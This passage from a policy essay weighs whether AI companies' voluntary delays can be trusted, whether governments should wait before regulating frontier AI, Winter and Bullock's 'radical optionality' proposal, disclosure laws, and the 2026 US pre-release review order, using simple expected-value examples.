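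A year-long halt is a much harder test. If the two kinds of company would accept one with probabilities of 30% and 1%, the November delay raises the chance that Anthropic would do so from about 16% to 23%. That is real evidence, but far from enough to justify relying on the company's discretion in the hardest cases. The evidence is also selective, because a company announces the delays it chooses but rarely the ones it considered and rejected.

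One case also can't show what Anthropic would have done under its old policy. It might have stopped for longer in November to meet the security standard, found that it had not reached the threshold, or rewritten the policy then. The old policy would have tied the end of a delay to a protection standard that the company had set years in advance. Amodei attributes the November delay to a higher standard that the company had adopted only shortly before. That standard may reflect what the company has learned, but the people who adopted it can also relax it.

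Better evidence will come in January 2027. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by the middle of that month, around the time the delay could end. If the company's security and alignment work is unfinished by then, extending the delay will be harder than starting it was, so an extension would be much stronger evidence of good judgement than the original six weeks. If training starts on time, outsiders will need to see what the company tested and what result would have made it wait longer.

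## Whether governments should wait to regulate AI

A law could settle what AI companies now decide for themselves, but a legislature that acts early may pass the wrong law. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, uses real-options theory to argue against hurrying. A regulator can act now or wait until it knows more, so a new rule has to be worth more than the flexibility lost by adopting it. Rinehart adds that existing law already applies to AI. American officials have consumer-protection and product-recall powers, and more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relate to AI.

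Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, made a stronger case for waiting in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin. Ball puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90% and takes AI-assisted bioweapons seriously, so his argument does not depend on dismissing the dangers. He fears that a premature law would lock society into solving the wrong problem. For example, a law aimed at rogue AI might suppress open models, which could be the best protection against a few companies becoming too powerful. Ball admits that open models might also be terrible, and he thinks this uncertainty is a reason not to take big steps yet.

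### Is a bad law harder to repeal than a good one is to pass?

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026) points out that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. When so few bills become law, both legislating early and waiting are riskier, because Congress might never repeal a bad law or pass a good one. A legislature has to assemble a majority before it can act, whereas a firm's managers can use a real option whenever they choose.

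The ten-year draft law discussed earlier gains 10 a year if it is sound and loses 5 a year if it is flawed. Suppose it has only a 40% chance of being sound, for an expected gain of 1 a year, and the legislature will learn in two years whether it is. Passing the law now is worth 10 + 24q, where q is the probability that the legislature could repeal it if it proved flawed. Waiting is worth 32p, where p is the probability that the legislature could pass it if it proved sound.

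If the chance of passing a sound law later (p) and the chance of repealing a flawed one (q) are both 50%, passing the law now is worth 22 and waiting is worth 16. If p is 80% and q is only 20%, passing the law now is worth 14.8 and waiting is worth 25.6. Whenever p and q are equal, the two kinds of flexibility cancel out, and the legislature should pass any draft whose expected effect is positive. The option argument for waiting therefore works only if repealing a flawed law is harder than passing a sound one later.

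Regulation is sometimes hard to reverse. Rules holding back nuclear power have lasted for decades, though Winter and Bullock think they have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths through air pollution. But President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI less than 15 months after it was issued. An industry that dislikes a law will also lobby against its passage and for its repeal, which makes the law harder to pass and easier to repeal.

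The case for waiting also depends on whether a late law could still prevent the harm. A legislature that is slow to regulate bad advice from chatbots can still prevent most of the future harm when it acts, but if dangerous model weights have already been published, a late law cannot prevent most of the harm they will cause. The money companies lose by complying with a mistaken law is usually easier to bear than that harm.

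### Do legislatures learn while they wait?

California's experience is good evidence that governments can wait to regulate AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened a group of experts, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025) presented the group's findings the following June, and these informed the final provisions of SB 53. Ball had opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 53, because new "reasoning" models had impressed him in the meantime.

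The delay also exposed a flaw in the first bill. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading reasoning model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but it shows how quickly a fixed threshold can become outdated. But California could have avoided this problem without waiting, because earlier versions of SB 1047 had a definition that was easier to update. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the fixed threshold to reassure startups.

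California learned from a study its governor commissioned, but the federal government did less to inform itself. The Biden administration proposed requiring companies building the most advanced models to report their safety tests and the measures protecting their weights, but officials abandoned the rule after Trump revoked the order behind it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the announcement alarmed officials and led the White House to reverse course and back some safety measures.

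The government was lucky that the warning came from a company that had chosen to hold its model back. Winter and Bullock think releasing a similar model to the public without warning would probably have been legal, which weakens Rinehart's claim that existing law is enough for now. Rinehart also writes that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. If so, a government that waits to regulate needs people who can detect those risks.

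### Paying to keep the option

Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, call their alternative "radical optionality". It rests on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that AI will transform society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and that such AI will arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what its benefits and risks will be, or how best to manage them.
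3. A technology this important to national security will eventually need some government oversight.
4. Governments will take years to build the capacity for that oversight.

They conclude that governments should avoid heavy rules for now but spend almost without limit on information, expertise and adaptable legal authority. The first three assumptions are compatible with waiting and doing nothing, but the fourth makes preparation urgent.

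| Area | What Winter and Bullock propose | What it would make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Companies report sensitive findings to government and publish the rest, and auditors later check both | Rules that fit the evidence |
| Whistleblowers | Legal protection for employees who report serious dangers, even if nobody has broken a law | Learning what a company has not reported |
| Testing | A permanent legal basis, more money and a wider role for CAISI, the federal testing centre | Checking companies' claims |
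| Staff | Easier hiring, better pay and a reserve of outside experts | A fast response in an emergency |
| Definitions | An agency updates the list of models that a law covers | Keeping a law current without passing another |
| Security | Federal standards for protecting models, perhaps as a condition of government contracts | Delaying a dangerous model before anyone steals it |
| State laws | Congress overrides them only once it has decided on a federal approach | Action by states if Congress does nothing |

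Most of these measures would require little work from developers. Winter and Bullock estimate that the abandoned federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. Governments would bear most of the cost, and the American government has spent little so far. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute receives ten times the funding of its American counterpart.

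A hypothetical example illustrates the value of spending on preparation. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI will start to do serious harm in three years, at a rate of 10 units a month until the government responds competently. A government that had merely waited would have the legal right to act, but would need 24 months to hire experts, arrange secure testing and write rules. A prepared government would have the same right and need only 3 months. Preparation therefore avoids 21 months of harm if the harm occurs, which is worth 0.3 × 21 × 10 = 63 units on average.

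Winter and Bullock say that preparation would be worth its cost even if there were a 95% chance of wasting the money. That is reasonable for the salaries of a few hundred experts, which are tiny compared with the possible harm. The argument is less convincing for political effort, which they also want to be almost unlimited. A Congress that passes 27 laws a year cannot devote unlimited effort to one subject, and a bill to fund testing may take the place of a bill to prevent harm.

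They deliberately left any expansion of emergency powers out of their plan, because a government could abuse such powers. A well-staffed agency might therefore discover that a model was dangerous and still have to ask Congress for the power to stop it.

### When to use the option, and who decides

One reader of AI Frontiers, which published Bullock's article, praised the proposal for separating the decision to build capacity from the decision to use it, but thought the second decision was harder. Officials who expect better evidence next year can always justify waiting again. Bullock concedes that people may disagree about when AI is dangerous enough to regulate. Winter and Bullock's best answer is that governments could adopt if-then rules, which make it harder to put off the decision indefinitely. But regulators would have the same trouble as Anthropic in telling whether a model had crossed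 a threshold.

Even when the evidence is clear, the agency may give in to the industry, do nothing, or use its powers too eagerly. In the example above, preparation would be worth 31.5 instead of 63 if the agency failed to act in half of the cases where it should. If it also imposed needless restrictions costing 100 units in a fifth of the cases where no serious harm was coming, the value would fall by another 14, to 17.5. Preparation could still be worthwhile, but only if it cost less than that, which is little more than a quarter of the cost a reliable agency would justify.

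Winter and Bullock reply mainly to the fear of overreach. They argue that reporting rules, testing and better hiring give officials little power to abuse, and that Congress and the White House can supervise the agencies. That supervision is a weak safeguard if the White House is itself the source of the abuse, a danger they acknowledge in discussing the administration's dispute with Anthropic. Another AI Frontiers reader pointed out that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which had policed much of the technology industry. The reader thought this would make it very difficult to build an expert staff. Winter and Bullock say much less about an agency that does too little. Public reporting would help, because outsiders could see what the agency had been told and ask why it had not acted.

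Some harms may never produce a clear warning. Another commenter gave the examples of a job applicant whom an AI system ranks 47th instead of 12th, and a borrower who pays 0.4% more for a loan. Nobody sues over one such case, but millions of them could change who gets jobs and credit. The proposal lets officials test a model before its release, so the commenter was not quite right to say that every measure in it responds to harm after it has happened. But a test for dangerous abilities would miss these small errors, and a whistleblower might not know about them. Finding them would take regular statistical checks of the decisions, which an agency could run only if companies had kept the records.

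Supporters of early binding rules worry instead that they will lose their chance to pass them. AI companies are growing richer and more influential, and public concern can fade. In CalMatters, Koji Flynn-Do of the Secure AI Project, a group that had supported SB 1047, agreed with the draft California report that the opportunity to regulate AI may soon pass. Winter and Bullock answer that much stricter proposals, such as a treaty banning the development of frontier AI, have no realistic chance of becoming law soon. They suggest that people who want such rules should support radical optionality and keep campaigning for stricter measures.

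This answer does not deal with the possibility that a mild law will satisfy voters who would otherwise have demanded a strict one. However, the defeat of SB 1047 did not prevent later regulation in California, where legislators passed another law the next year. In 2025, a budget bill in Congress threatened later regulation more directly by including a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. Supporters of waiting should have opposed that ban too, because it would have taken away the states' option to act without giving anyone new information.

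### Disclosure laws as a way to learn

California, New York and the European Union have so far mostly required AI developers to provide information. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make developers publish their safety frameworks. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies must write a safety framework as well as a separate report on how each model complies with it, and must send some of this material to the European AI Office.

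Public disclosure and confidential reporting suit different kinds of information. When a company publishes its plans, academics and rivals can examine them at no cost to the government, but the company will leave out trade secrets and anything that would help an attacker. A confidential report can include these, provided the recipient can understand them and keep them safe. Winter and Bullock think state governments generally lack that ability, so they would leave confidential reporting to the federal government. They also have doubts about Europe, and in a podcast with Rozenshtein they discussed the risk that it will regulate without the expertise to enforce its rules (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock 2026, *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*).

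The draft law with a 40% chance of being sound can be used to estimate roughly what disclosure is worth. Suppose the legislature can pass a law at any time but can't repeal one. If it waits two years and learns nothing, it will pass the law then and gain 8, compared with 10 for acting now. If it learns whether the law is sound, its expected gain is 32. If the probability of learning is i, waiting is worth 8 + 24i, which is better than acting now when i is above about 8%. Above that threshold, each additional ten percentage points are worth 2.4, so a disclosure law that raises i by that much is worth passing if it costs less than 2.4, even if it prevents no harm directly.

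The laws do have gaps. SB 53 protects only whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks, so an engineer who came across a danger by chance might not qualify. The EU protects people who report breaches of EU law, but generally not those who report dangers that break no law. A developer's own documents also need checking, so Winter and Bullock would add audits once the reporting rules are in place.

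### The American review system

The Trump administration took a different approach in 2026. Under Executive Order 14409, which the president signed on 2 June, the government asks developers for access to their most capable models before release. The order allows up to 30 days for this review. An earlier draft allowed up to 90, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The review period comes before the developer shares the model with "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and not just before public release, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*.

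The order leaves it to the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models it covers, with the help of a classified test of hacking ability, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*. Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary system could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part.

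Developers soon had reason to doubt that they could decline. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It did not get what Axios described as a green light for a broad launch until July. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, found that officials had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases.

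Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, that these steps together amount to licensing, because a company that has seen a rival punished will treat a request as an order. The center politically opposes the administration, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, where Ball works, reaches the same conclusion. The evidence for that conclusion is strong, though OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to cooperate.

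The administration finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline but has not published it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials showed it to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for its release. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it, and in October the government withheld all 30 records it had found. One of them is the seven-page framework itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

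These events partly contradict Winter and Bullock's fourth assumption. The government went from alarm to a working review system in about four months, not years. But it gained the power to delay a model faster than it developed a public standard for using that power, and their patient preparation is meant to provide that standard.

### What discretion costs developers

Rinehart concedes that a regulator's freedom to decide later creates uncertainty for companies. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), by late June some in the tech industry, which had backed Trump heavily, longed for a return to Biden-style regulation.

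Unpredictable reviews can do more damage than slow ones. Suppose a company has to set a launch date in advance to reserve computers and sign up customers. It loses a day's sales for each day before the launch. If the review runs past the planned date, idle computers and compensation cost it the equivalent of another three days' sales for each extra day. The review is equally likely to take 10, 30 or 50 days.

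If the company sets the launch for day 30, its expected loss is about 57 days' sales. Day 50 is a better choice because the company loses 50 days' sales but never misses the date. Although the average review takes 30 days, the company would be better off with a fixed 45-day review. A government that published a firm deadline could therefore give its testers more time and still leave developers better off.

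Smaller developers have a harder problem, because those that have not seen the framework cannot tell whether it will cover their next model. Bernanke's bad news principle implies that they have reason to put off large investments until they find out. Conner also fears that secret rules would allow favouritism. An administration could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back a company while letting its competitor go ahead.

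The government has good reason to keep its hacking test secret. If it published the test, developers could train their models to get the result they wanted, and attackers might learn which weaknesses worried officials most. But neither reason justifies hiding how long a review takes, how trusted partners are chosen or how to appeal. Conner proposes that Congress give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. This would add the power to act that Winter and Bullock left out, with some protection against abuse. Officials could still change their decisions as they learned more, as under Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, but developers would know what kind of evidence could change a decision.
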